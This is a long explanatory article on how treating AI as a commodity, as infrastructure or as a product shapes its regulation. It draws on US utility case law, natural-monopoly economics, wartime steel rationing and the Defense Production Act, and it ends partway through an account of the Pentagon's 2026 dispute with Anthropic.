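# How Treating AI as a Commodity, as Infrastructure or as a Product Changes Its Regulation

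## The three classifications and the layers of AI they apply to

The regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws and official decisions about how people may build, sell and use AI systems. Governments usually adapt these rules from the ones they already apply to things like steel, railways, electricity or household goods, and their choice depends heavily on what kind of thing they take AI to be.

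A customer in October 2026 could buy three different things that people call AI. The first is an hour on an H100, a chip that Nvidia designs for AI work. That hour cost $2.74 on an index of actual transactions, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The second is online access to a large model that runs on someone else's computers, which a software company uses to build its own service. The third is a chatbot app for a phone. An official looking at the chip-hours will probably want to know whether there are enough of them and whether a rival country is buying them up. The software company worries that the model's owner will raise the price, cut off its access or bring out a competing service. If the chatbot gives a diabetic the wrong insulin dose, the family will ask why the company put it on sale.

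### Three framings

A framing is a choice about what kind of thing AI is. Some framings only suggest rules, while others trigger them by law. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a survey of 55 analogies for AI, has examples of both. People who call data the new oil think of a traded good that belongs to whoever extracts it, and tend not to ask how the data came about. People who call data a public utility think of public investment and of new institutions, such as data trusts, to manage it. Neither phrase has legal force, but comparing a chatbot to a search engine could affect a company's liability under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, which shields online services from liability for content that their users post. A court that accepted the comparison might extend some of that shield to the company behind the chatbot, but a court that treated the chatbot's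 output as the company's own content would not.

Most economic and safety rules for AI fit one of three framings. Under the resource framing (or commodity framing), governments treat AI, or the computing power behind it, as a scarce and largely interchangeable input to allocate, trade or keep from rivals. The industry calls this computing power "compute" and usually measures it in chip-hours or total operations. The main concerns are shortage and rivalry. A government can issue a priority order, which requires suppliers to fill certain contracts before all others. It can also tax imports or forbid exports. Or it can leave allocation to a market and support that market with published prices and futures contracts, which are standardised, exchange-traded agreements whose value depends on the later price of something.

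Compute fits this description imperfectly. In August 2026 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, asked the public how exchanges should handle futures on compute. The CFTC's *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026) calls compute a "scarce, capital-intensive commodity", but it also gives the agency's preliminary view that compute may lack some properties that traded commodities usually have, including fungibility. A good is fungible if one unit can replace another without adjusting for quality or source, as with wheat of a given grade. The price of a chip-hour varies with the provider, the region and the contract, and most of the money is spent through private deals with unpublished terms. In the EconoTimes figures for mid-October, an H100 hour was $2.74 on the transaction index, while the median advertised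 price across 36 listings was $3.53, or 29% more. Some of that gap is the usual difference between list prices and what buyers pay. CME Group, an exchange operator, had hoped to open trading in compute futures in early October, but Campbell, in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*, reported that it would not have approval by then.

Under the infrastructure framing, governments treat AI as a shared input to many activities, so the main question is who may use it and on what terms. The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for publicly controlled AI, writes of "shared means to many ends" in its paper *Public AI* and compares AI with railways, electricity and broadcasting. The problems under this framing are exclusion and monopoly. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes AI infrastructure as a "gatekeeping layer", meaning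 that whoever controls the computing resources influences who can develop advanced models and who stays dependent on outside suppliers.

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) set out many tools for this problem. A legislature can make a provider a common carrier, which must serve all customers on reasonable and equal terms. It can add rate regulation, in which an agency sets or approves prices, usually so that the firm recovers its costs plus an allowed return on capital. Structural separation goes further and bars the owner of a network from competing in the businesses that depend on it. Interoperability rules require systems to work together so that customers can switch providers. A public option is a service the state offers alongside private ones.

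People who favour the infrastructure framing disagree about which of these remedies to use. Narechania and Sitaraman want rules that bind private firms before harm occurs, because they expect antitrust suits afterwards to work less well. The Public AI Network mainly wants to build public systems. It argues that technology companies often withdraw from a regulated market rather than change their plans, and that regulation can slow a technology down but does not let citizens steer it. Both camps rely on the idea that parts of AI tend towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply the market more cheaply than two or more could. The case for either remedy is much weaker where several suppliers compete and customers can switch between them. American courts also spent decades arguing over which industries the state could treat as utilities.

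Under the product framing, governments treat AI as something a company puts on the market, with the maker responsible for its safety and defects. The obvious concern is injury, and the tools are pre-sale safety standards, testing, recalls and lawsuits for damages. An advantage is that most countries already have the agencies, courts and case law for this approach. The Institute for Law & AI points to two gaps. Product safety law may not cover risks that arise while a developer is still building a system, before there is anything to sell. It is also poorly suited to harms to fundamental rights that are hard to describe as a consumer's loss. For example, if an employer's screening software marks down thousands of applicants because of their surnames, the people harmed are not the ones who bought the software, and the employer may be satisfied with it.

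### The AI stack

An AI service depends on several industries, which Narechania and Sitaraman sort into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Together these layers make up the AI stack. In their example, a user asks ChatGPT for a joke. In 2024, the ChatGPT application sent that request to OpenAI's model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's Azure cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, adds energy as a fifth layer beneath the chips, and governments already regulate energy as a utility.

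Nvidia dominates the chip layer. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Nvidia's chips make up most of the world's AI compute. In the third quarter of its 2027 financial year, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion, of which $107.6 billion came from data centres, up 110% in a year. AMD and Huawei also sell AI chips, and Google and Amazon design their own.

The cloud layer consists of the data centres, servers and networks that companies rent out. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives Synergy Research Group's figures for the third quarter of 2026. Amazon Web Services had 26% of the world market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, with Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each. These figures cover all cloud infrastructure services, so they are only a rough guide to the AI part. A year earlier the three leaders had 29%, 20% and 13%, so their combined share fell only from 62% to 61% while the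 market grew by 55%. This supports Narechania and Sitaraman's 2024 judgement that the basic structure of the AI supply chain was stable enough to regulate despite how fast the technology was changing. But some new companies have gained small shares. SpaceX, which bought the model developer xAI earlier in the year, has 3%. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, have 2% each. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle for profit and some to merge.

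Market share in the cloud also differs from ownership of compute. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Meta is not among the cloud sellers that Haranas lists, since it has mostly bought chips for its own use. A duty to serve all customers would bind firms that sell to the public, so it might not apply to Meta. A priority order to chip suppliers could still put other buyers ahead of it.

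Narechania and Sitaraman divide the model layer into data, the models themselves and the ways of accessing them. The most important models are foundation models, which are large models that developers train for general use and that others use to build many applications. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the main developers. Some foundation models are available on a model hub, a site where anyone can download a copy to modify and run. Others stay under their owner's control, and outsiders can use them only through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another.

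Applications are the layer most people use directly. They include ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude app, Google's Gemini app, and many services from smaller companies that rent access to another company's model.

The commodity framing best fits chips and the hours of chip time that cloud companies rent out. Chips are countable and scarce, and they cross borders as physical goods that customs officers can stop. The infrastructure framing suits the cloud because a few sellers supply a large share of the companies that build AI. The product framing suits applications because they have a seller, a customer and a recognisable use against which to judge defects.

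Models are harder to classify. When customers can use a model only through an API, its owner can set terms for each customer and cut any of them off, which leads to complaints like those of railway customers. A downloaded model is more like a product that has left the factory. Its maker can no longer refuse service to anyone, so equal-access rules have little effect, but questions about defects still make sense. Models can also fit the commodity classification to some extent. The CFTC notes that a futures contract might specify a number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, instead of an hour on a particular chip.

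Companies that operate at several layers add to the difficulty. According to Epoch AI, Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of chips it designed itself. It also runs the third-largest cloud, trains the Gemini models and offers them to the public. An export control on chips, an access rule for clouds and a safety rule for chatbots could all apply to Google, and they might not be compatible.

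### General-purpose technology

Economists call the whole AI stack a general-purpose technology. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the idea in *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), with the steam engine, the electric motor and semiconductors as examples. Such a technology spreads to many industries, keeps improving over a long period, and has what they called innovational complementarities. This means that when the technology improves, its users gain more from inventing things of their own, and their inventions in turn make it more worthwhile to improve the technology. For example, small, cheap electric motors let factory owners give each machine its own motor and rearrange the whole factory, which created a demand for better motors.

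AI plausibly has all three features of a general-purpose technology, but that classification doesn't determine what a government should do. The term describes how a technology affects the economy, not whether the supply is short, whether one firm controls it or whether it hurts people. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg's own examples came under different rules. Governments sent inspectors after steam boilers exploded. Electric motors remained ordinary goods, while the grid that powered them became a regulated utility. Semiconductors are now subject to export controls. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg did argue that inventors and users invest too little and too late because each captures only part of the gains from their work. That is a reason for governments to spend money or coordinate investment, but it leaves open whether they should spend it on chips, research or a public cloud.

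The survey *AI is Like…* similarly lists themes such as ubiquity, increasing returns to scale and inequality for AI as "the new electricity". For AI as a product, it lists procurement and product safety regulation.

### Why steel, railways and electricity

Governments have tried each framing's tools in an older industry for long enough to learn where they fail. Steel is the example of a resource. Mills sell it by grade, governments have rationed it in wartime and taxed it at the border, and buyers now have published prices and futures. Railways are the classic example of exclusion. A farmer with a single line nearby had no other practical way to get grain to a distant market, so legislators imposed duties to serve and limits on rates. Electricity spans nearly the whole range of framings. One set of wires in a street is cheaper than two, so utilities became monopolies under price regulation.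 Many governments later separated the business of running the wires from that of generating power. Public money paid for lines to farms that private companies had not served, and electrical appliances needed their own safety standards.

| Framing | Typical tool | Historical industry | Nearest layer of the AI stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resource | Priority orders and rationing | Steel | Chips, cloud |
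| Resource | Tariffs and export controls | Steel | Chips |
| Resource | Published prices and futures contracts | Steel | Cloud |
| Infrastructure | Equal access and rate regulation | Railways | Cloud, models |
| Infrastructure | Structural separation | Electricity | Cloud, models |
| Infrastructure | Public supply and public finance | Electricity | Cloud |
| Product | Safety standards and liability | Electrical goods | Applications |

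None of these industries matches compute exactly. A buyer can stockpile steel, but an unrented hour of chip time is lost, which makes compute more like electricity. The CFTC also cites electricity as a commodity that people cannot buy in bulk ahead of time and store for later. But a kilowatt-hour does the same work today as it did in 1930, while chips change every year or two. Nvidia has already followed the H100 with the B200 and now with its Vera Rubin systems, so an official who wants to ration an hour of compute or cap its price has to specify the chip.

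## How courts decided which industries could be regulated as utilities

For nearly sixty years, under American court rulings, a state's power to cap a company's prices or decide who could compete with it depended on what kind of business the company ran. The Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids a state to deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law, and companies argued that price caps deprived them of property. Judges answered that a state could cap the prices of a business "affected with a public interest", but they disagreed over which businesses those were.

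### Grain elevators

In the 1870s, grain from seven or eight western states passed through Chicago on its way east and was stored there in large warehouses called elevators. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen elevators and agreed on storage prices, which they published in the newspapers every January. In 1871 Illinois passed a law requiring elevator owners in large cities to get a licence and capping their charge at two cents a bushel for the first thirty days. Munn and Scott, who ran the Northwestern Elevator, never got a licence and charged the agreed price, which was above the cap. An Illinois court fined them $100.

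In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the fine. Chief Justice Morrison Waite relied on Lord Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, who had written that the owner of the only wharf in a port could not charge whatever he liked, because every ship had to unload there. Waite thought the Chicago firms were in much the same position, because they stood in the "gateway of commerce" and took a toll from everyone who passed, which might amount to a "virtual" monopoly. It didn't matter to him that the business was new, or that the owners had built their elevators before the law existed. Waite declined to judge whether two cents was a fair price. If any set of facts could justify the law, he assumed those facts existed. He wrote that people who thought legislators had abused their power should vote them out.

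This reasoning left two possible tests. One was whether customers had to go through a bottleneck, as with the wharf. The other came from Waite's statement that property takes on a public interest when its use is "of public consequence" and affects the community at large, which is true of almost any big business. Justice Stephen Field, dissenting, called the principle "subversive of the rights of private property". The Supreme Court reaffirmed *Munn* in 1892, allowing New York to cap elevator charges at five-eighths of a cent a bushel. But by the 1920s the justices were reading "public interest" narrowly, and they refused to let states regulate the sale of food or clothing on this ground.

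### Ice

In 1925 Oklahoma's legislature declared that making and selling ice was a public business. It barred anyone from entering the trade without a licence from the state's Corporation Commission, which could refuse one if existing plants already met local needs. The New State Ice Company, which held a licence and had invested $500,000 in Oklahoma City, sued to stop a man named Liebmann from building a rival plant there without applying for a licence. The company lost in two lower courts and then, by six votes to two, in the U.S. Supreme Court's *New State Ice Co. v. Liebmann* (1932).

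Writing for the majority, Justice George Sutherland compared ice with cotton ginning, which separates the fibre from the seed and which Oklahoma already licensed. Cotton was the state's main industry, and few growers could afford their own gin, so they were at the mercy of whoever ran the local one. Sutherland didn't think ice buyers were in this position, since anyone with electricity or gas could buy a kitchen appliance that made ice. Even if ice was indispensable, so were food and clothing. He found the trade "as essentially private in its nature as the business of the grocer", and he thought the licence worked against consumers because it let an established company shut out a competitor. By the same logic, a shoemaker could stop a rival from opening a shop because the town already had enough shoes.

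Justice Louis Brandeis, joined by Justice Harlan Stone, dissented and compared ice to water, gas and electricity. Oklahoma was too hot for natural ice, households and dairies needed a daily supply, and mechanical refrigerators were still a relative luxury. The trade also tended towards monopoly. Ice from a distant plant could not compete with ice made locally, so each town was a separate market, and a plant's fixed costs stayed much the same however little it sold. Testimony in the case indicated that only six or seven places in the state, with at most 235,000 of its roughly two million people, had even "a semblance of competition". Some communities had no ice at all. Brandeis expected that opening a second plant in a town that one could supply would lead to a ruinous price war and then worse service.

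Sutherland and Brandeis disagreed partly about the facts. Refrigerators eventually replaced the ice trade, as Sutherland's argument implied, but Brandeis was probably more accurate about who in Oklahoma could afford one in 1932. But his facts make a better case for controlling prices than for controlling entry. Oklahoma had been setting ice prices since 1908 wherever it found a local monopoly, and it could have continued to do so with Liebmann in business. Brandeis accepted that the licence would create monopolies, but he thought they were tolerable because the commission could end one whenever the public interest required it.

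Sutherland and Brandeis also disagreed about who should decide whether a business was public in character. Sutherland thought judges should. Brandeis conceded that a legislature could not turn any business into a utility simply by saying so, but he thought judges should ask only whether the legislature's belief that the business needed regulating was reasonable. He wrote that the separate category of businesses affected with a public interest "rests upon historical error", and that the Constitution allowed any regulation "reasonably required and appropriate for the public protection". He also wanted states to have room to make mistakes, so that a single state could "serve as a laboratory" without risk to the rest of the country.

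### Milk

Two years later the Court took a position much like Brandeis's. In 1932 New York's dairy farmers were selling milk for well below the cost of producing it. After thirteen hearings and a 473-page report, the state legislature created a Milk Control Board, which set the price of a quart at nine cents in shops and ten cents delivered. Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts of milk and a five-cent loaf of bread for eighteen cents. The milk alone should have cost that much, so a court convicted him of undercutting the legal price.

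Nebbia argued that a state could fix prices only for utilities and monopolies. In *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the milk industry was neither, but upheld his conviction. Justice Owen Roberts, who had voted with the majority in the ice case, wrote that there was no fixed list of industries whose prices a state could control. The phrase "affected with a public interest" meant only that the state had an adequate reason to control an industry. He added that even *Munn* had not required a true monopoly. In an 1894 case from North Dakota, the Court had allowed a cap on elevator charges although about 600 elevators along a single railway line competed keenly. From then on, a price law would satisfy the due process clause if it was not arbitrary or discriminatory and was reasonably related to a proper purpose. New York's law set a minimum price to protect producers,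 whereas the law in *Munn* had set a maximum.

The Supreme Court never overruled the ice decision, but according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *New State Ice Company v. Liebmann*, later cases have effectively superseded it. A legislature no longer has to prove that an industry is a utility before it controls prices or entry. Other constitutional limits, such as the protection of free speech, still apply.

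The utility label continued to influence legislators because it brought a ready-made set of rules. When Oklahoma's lawmakers declared ice a public business, they gave the commission the powers it already used for utilities, so they didn't need to invent a new regime. Labels also matter once legislators have written them into statutes. An agency with power over "common carriers" cannot regulate a company that falls outside that term, which is why the classification of broadband has been litigated for years.

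Legislators also applied the utility label loosely. *Regulation of Natural Monopolies* (Joskow, 2005) lists trucking and airlines among the industries whose prices and entry American governments controlled even though they clearly were not natural monopolies. Economists and policymakers attacked these controls from the 1970s, and many have since been removed. With judges mostly no longer ruling on the question, economic tests became the main way to decide whether to regulate an industry this way.

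### The natural monopoly test

The natural monopoly test compares the cost of one supplier with the cost of several. If C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q, and two firms would split the total output Q into q1 and q2, the condition is:

C(Q) < C(q1) + C(q2)

Joskow adds that one firm must be able to supply the market at a lower cost than two or more firms could, at every level of output that customers might demand. Economists call such a cost function subadditive. Because the definition depends on costs, the number of sellers doesn't show whether a market is a natural monopoly. Five firms may share a market that one could supply at a lower cost, and a market may have only one firm because of patents, mergers or luck.

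The usual example is a large fixed cost and a low unit cost. Suppose that any firm in an industry has to spend $100 million a year before it sells anything, and then $1 on each unit. If customers want 50 million units, one firm can supply them for $150 million, or $3 each. Two firms with half the market each would spend $125 million apiece, for a total of $250 million, or $5 a unit. The second firm always adds exactly $100 million, however large the market becomes, but that sum matters less and less:

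| Units sold | Cost with one firm | Cost with two firms | Extra cost of the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | $150 million | $250 million | 67% |
| 500 million | $600 million | $700 million | 17% |
| 5 billion | $5.1 billion | $5.2 billion | 2% |

All three rows pass the test. In the last row, though, most governments would probably pay 2% more to have two competing suppliers, since a monopolist could easily raise its price by more than that.

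Growth can also end a natural monopoly if unit costs rise when a firm gets too big. Joskow uses the cost function C(q) = 1 + q². One firm producing 2 units has a cost of 5, while two firms producing 1 each have a total cost of 4. The single firm is cheaper only while total output stays below the square root of 2, or about 1.41. So a town with one ice plant might be a natural monopoly when it is small and stop being one as it grows. Brandeis thought a second plant was wasteful in small towns, but that the waste in larger ones came from duplicate delivery rounds. Oklahoma's licence rule covered the whole state and treated small and large towns alike.

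A monopolist can pass the test and still face competition. According to Knowledge Problem's *Economic Foundations*, an article on the theory, rivals are kept out by sunk fixed costs, which a firm cannot recover by using or selling the assets elsewhere. A railway tunnel, for example, is worth little to anyone who isn't running trains through it, while an airline that abandons a route can fly the same aircraft somewhere else.

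Passing the test also does not show that regulation will help. American antitrust law lets a company hold monopoly power that it gained through its technology or skill, so it does little about high prices in a true natural monopoly. This is the main argument for controlling prices directly. But regulators make mistakes and companies adapt to the rules, so Joskow asks whether an imperfect market is better or worse than imperfect regulation.

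### Frischmann's test for infrastructure

The natural monopoly test deals with the cost of supplying something. The law professor Brett Frischmann looks at what people do with it. For Frischmann (2005), a resource is infrastructure if it meets three criteria:

1. People can use it without using it up for others.
2. Society wants it mainly because people need it to produce other things.
3. They can use it to produce a wide range of goods and services, including ones that markets don't price well.

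An idea fully meets the first criterion because any number of people can use it at once, while an apple fails it. Roads and computer networks are in between, since one more car doesn't affect other drivers at night but delays them at rush hour. Frischmann calls these "partially (non)rival" and includes them because their owners can manage congestion or add capacity.

The third criterion matters most for policy. If a road carries only lorries full of goods for sale, the companies that own the goods will pay roughly what the road is worth to them. Frischmann thinks markets handle this kind of infrastructure fairly well, provided the companies using it compete. But people also use roads for things that bring in little or no money, such as visiting relatives. A researcher who publishes basic findings online may benefit thousands of strangers but be unable to pay much for the connection. In such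 cases users will pay less than their use is worth to society, so the argument for open access on equal terms is stronger, even if the owner faces competition.

The two tests can give different answers. Ice in a small Oklahoma town might have been a natural monopoly, but ice is a rival good, so it was not infrastructure on Frischmann's definition. The Chicago elevators had capacity that many farmers could share, and people wanted them only as a step in selling grain. But they fail Frischmann's third criterion because they served one kind of good, so the remaining reason to regulate them is their bottleneck position. New York lawfully regulated milk even though it fails both tests.

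### Model training, model use and cloud computing

**Model training** looks most like the numerical example. A developer pays for chips, data and staff before it has anything to sell, and can then copy the finished model at almost no cost. Narechania and Sitaraman cite earlier work in which Narechania argues that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly even on a narrow definition. The strength of the case for natural monopoly depends largely on how the cost of developing a model compares with the cost of running it. Suppose development costs $1 billion and serving all customers over the model's life costs $10 billion. A second developer with an equivalent model would raise the industry's total from $11 billion to $12 billion, or 9%. If serving everyone cost only $1 billion, the second developer would raise the total by 50%.

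To apply the test, an official would need to know the full cost of developing a model, including failed training runs and later revisions, and the cost of serving customers over the model's lifetime. Both change with each generation of models. The official would also have to find out how readily customers switch between models, because Joskow's condition assumes that firms make the same product. If one developer's model is better at writing code and another's is better at translation, the two developers are not simply duplicating each other's work. The official could more easily establish that the money spent on training is sunk, because a developer whose model fails can resell its chips but not the training run.

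A finished model meets Frischmann's criteria quite easily. Any number of people can use copies of it, just as they can share an idea, and they use it to produce software, advertising, medical research and schoolwork. This is a reason to value wide access, but it doesn't settle who should pay for training the next model.

**Model use** is different because every request takes up chip time. A large provider can save money by processing many requests together and by serving customers in different time zones, which keeps its chips busy. If those savings stop growing at a modest size, several companies could run the same model at about the same cost. Officials could check this fairly directly with downloadable models, because many companies can host an identical one. They could compare the hosts' costs per million tokens at different volumes, with the same chips and response times.

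Using a model resembles using a road on Frischmann's first criterion. Testing this would require measuring how often providers run short of capacity and what an extra request costs them, including electricity, when they have spare chips. Testing the second criterion would require measuring how much use goes into producing something else and how much is conversation that people enjoy for its own sake.

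**Cloud computing** combines large fixed costs, such as buildings, power connections, networks and software, with servers that a provider adds as demand grows. To judge whether the market can support three big sellers at the lowest cost, officials would need to compare the cost of a chip-hour for providers of different sizes within the same region, since a data centre on another continent may be too slow or legally unsuitable for some customers. The current number of sellers and concentration figures would not show this. Officials would also need to separate sunk costs, such as a grid connection, from the cost of chips, which a provider can move or sell.

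The cloud easily meets Frischmann's second and third criteria, since customers use it to run hospitals, shops, laboratories and games. It meets the first only in part, because customers can share a data centre with spare capacity but two of them cannot run separate jobs at full speed on the same chip. *Infrastructure and General Purpose Technologies* (Hogendorn and Frischmann, 2017) distinguishes railways and the internet, which fit common notions of infrastructure, from the steam engine and the computer, which do not. A cloud is a large collection of computers that customers reach through a network, so whether it counts as infrastructure may depend on the service. Shared storage and networking are closer to the railway, while a chip that one customer reserves for a year is closer to the computer.

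Most of these cost figures are in the companies' private accounts. Under *Nebbia*, an American legislature could regulate without seeing them as long as it had a reasonable basis for acting, but a commission setting a price for a chip-hour or a million tokens would need the figures.

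## Government allocation of scarce supply, from wartime steel to AI

When a material is scarce, a government can go beyond capping its price and decide who gets how much. The United States did this with steel during the Second World War and again during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress passed for the Korean War, is still in use, and in February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic.

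### Rationing steel

Early in the Second World War, American officials tried to allocate steel with priority ratings. A military buyer put a rating such as A-1-a on an order, and the mill had to fill orders with higher ratings first. The ratings did not limit how much a customer could order. The armed services soon gave top ratings to more work than the mills could supply, so officials added new ratings above the top one. A shipyard might get all the plate for a hull and then wait months for the pipes.

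The War Production Board, which managed war industry, announced a replacement in November 1942. The Controlled Materials Plan, largely the work of an investment banker named Ferdinand Eberstadt, covered only steel, copper and aluminium. Nearly every weapon needed at least one of the three, so the Board could control production as a whole without tracking millions of parts. By July 1943 an allotment reached a mill in five steps:

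1. Each "claimant agency", such as the Army, the Navy or the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of each metal it would need in the coming quarters. It relied on bills of materials, in which contractors listed the metal that went into each tank or ship.
2. A committee at the Board added up the claims, compared them with what the mills could produce, and cut them to fit.
3. The Board gave each agency an allotment in tons for the quarter.
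4. The agency divided its tons among its main contractors, who passed shares on to their subcontractors. Makers of standard parts that went into many weapons, such as electric motors, got their metal from the Board directly.
5. The manufacturer wrote its allotment number on an order to a mill, and the mill had to accept the order, within limits that the Board set.

Suppose the agencies wanted 20 million tons in a quarter when the mills could roll 15 million. Under the ratings, orders for all 20 million would have gone to the mills, and some contractors would have learned late that their steel wasn't coming. Under the plan, the Board would have cut 5 million tons from the agencies' requests before anyone placed an order.

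This worked partly because mills sold steel in standard grades and shapes, so a contractor could use its allotment at any mill with spare capacity. Engineers could also say fairly exactly how many tons went into a tank, so the Board could check the agencies' claims, which they had good reason to inflate.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act less than three months after the Korean War began, and the Commerce Department used the law to bring back the plan in July 1951. The department dropped general rationing in 1953 but kept a smaller system for military orders. That system's descendant, the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, rates orders DX or DO. DX orders go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of ordinary commercial orders.

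### The steel seizure of 1952

Allotments determined who got steel but couldn't keep the mills running. The steelworkers' contracts expired at the end of 1951. A federal board recommended a raise, but the companies refused to pay it unless the government, which also controlled prices, let them charge much more for steel. The union called a strike for 9 April 1952. The night before, President Harry Truman ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to take over most of the country's mills, arguing that a stoppage would endanger the troops in Korea.

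Truman had other options. The Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 let a president ask a court to delay a strike for 80 days. While debating that law, Congress had voted down an amendment that would have allowed seizures. The Defense Production Act at the time also let the government requisition property, but the government's lawyers called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the power to seize them had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has had more influence on later courts. He thought a president was strongest when acting with Congress's authorisation, on uncertain ground when Congress had been silent, and weakest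 when acting against its wishes. He put the seizure in the last group. Chief Justice Fred Vinson, dissenting, thought that until Congress had time to respond, a wartime president could act to protect military programmes it had already approved.

The steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days. The ruling didn't affect the Controlled Materials Plan, which Congress had authorised, or limit what Congress could authorise in future. A company that resists an order under the Defense Production Act therefore has to argue mainly about what the statute allows.

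### What the Defense Production Act permits

The Defense Production Act of 1950 granted seven powers. In 1953 Congress dropped four of them, covering requisitions, price and wage ceilings, labour disputes and consumer credit, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The remaining three are known by their title numbers.

**Title I** lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and put them ahead of all others. It also lets him allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary. Wilful refusal is a crime, punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the military's needs can't otherwise be met without seriously disrupting that market.

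**Title III** lets the government offer loans, loan guarantees and purchases to get companies to expand production. **Title VII**, among other things, lets it gather information from industry. President Biden used Title VII in 2023 to make AI developers report on their training runs and safety tests, in an order that President Trump later rescinded.

Another provision forbids using the Act for price or wage controls unless Congress specifically agrees. So the government could require Nvidia to fill federal orders first, but it couldn't use the Act to cap what Nvidia charges everyone else.

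Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has recently done for a few months at a time. Those provisions lapsed in October 2025 and came back in November, and a law passed that December moved their expiry from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). In early September 2026 Trump signed a stopgap funding law that runs to 11 December, as GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reported. The August draft from the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) extended farm and food programmes to 11 December and extended the Act alongside them, so the Act probably has the same deadline, which was less than a week away on 5 December.

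Presidents now use the Defense Production Act for much more than weapons. Trump invoked it for munitions in June 2026, but by October the administration was also spending the Act's funds on a natural gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York, according to Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026). In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Colin Grabow complains that the Act has become a "general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention" under both parties. A pending bill to modernise the Act, H.R. 7688, would widen its definition of national defence to include preparing for public health emergencies, according to Legis1. It would also move key powers from the president to a committee and agency heads.

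### Rationing AI chips

The government could probably use Title I of the Defense Production Act to buy AI chips ahead of other customers. Nvidia already sells them to all kinds of buyers, so the order would be much like an order for steel plate.

A Controlled Materials Plan for chips would be harder to run than the wartime plan. TSMC makes Nvidia's most advanced chips largely in Taiwan, where an American priority rating has no legal force. Officials would also struggle to check companies' requests against a bill of materials, because a tank needs a known amount of steel but a company training a model can nearly always use more chips.

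The best-known proposal of this kind in Congress was simpler. The GAIN AI Act, which the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren championed in 2025, would have attached conditions to export licences for advanced AI chips. A company that wanted to sell such chips to China, or to another country under an American arms embargo, would have had to certify that:

- American buyers had had the first chance to buy the chips.
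- It had no backlog of American orders for them.
- The export wouldn't delay American orders.
- Foreign buyers weren't getting better prices or terms.

The bill's supporters argued that American start-ups and universities were waiting for chips while Nvidia sold to a rival country. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the largest buyers, backed it, as did Anthropic. Nvidia replied that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, and that the bill would fix a problem that didn't exist. Other opponents thought the bill would hand the Chinese market to Huawei.

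Nvidia's argument is strongest for older chips that few Americans want. It is weaker where the chips for China use the same factory lines and memory as the newest ones, since making one then leaves less capacity for the other. The supporters' case also had a weakness, because the bill would have ranked buyers by nationality without ranking American buyers against each other. A university would still have been bidding against Microsoft for any chips that stayed in the country. And there would have been a backlog for as long as demand exceeded supply, so the certificate could have worked as a ban.

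The Senate passed the measure in October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, but House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final version that December. The Commerce Department included part of the idea in its January 2026 licensing rules, which require companies selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China to certify that American customers won't go short.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

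The Pentagon's threat in February 2026 concerned a model it already had, Anthropic's Claude, which military and intelligence agencies had been using since 2024. Anthropic's terms for these agencies allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons fire without human involvement.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts what happened next. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses", and in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered similar wording for every AI contract. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on surveillance and weapons. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that existing law didn't account for what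 AI makes possible in surveillance, so a lawful use could still do serious harm. On weapons, he argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough, given the harm a mistake could do. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to accept. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would either designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that the military couldn't do without it. Officials seem to have been closer to the second view. Claude was then the only AI model used in the military's most sensitive work, and a defence official quoted in Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until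 Friday to back down on AI safeguards* said, "we need them and we need them now".

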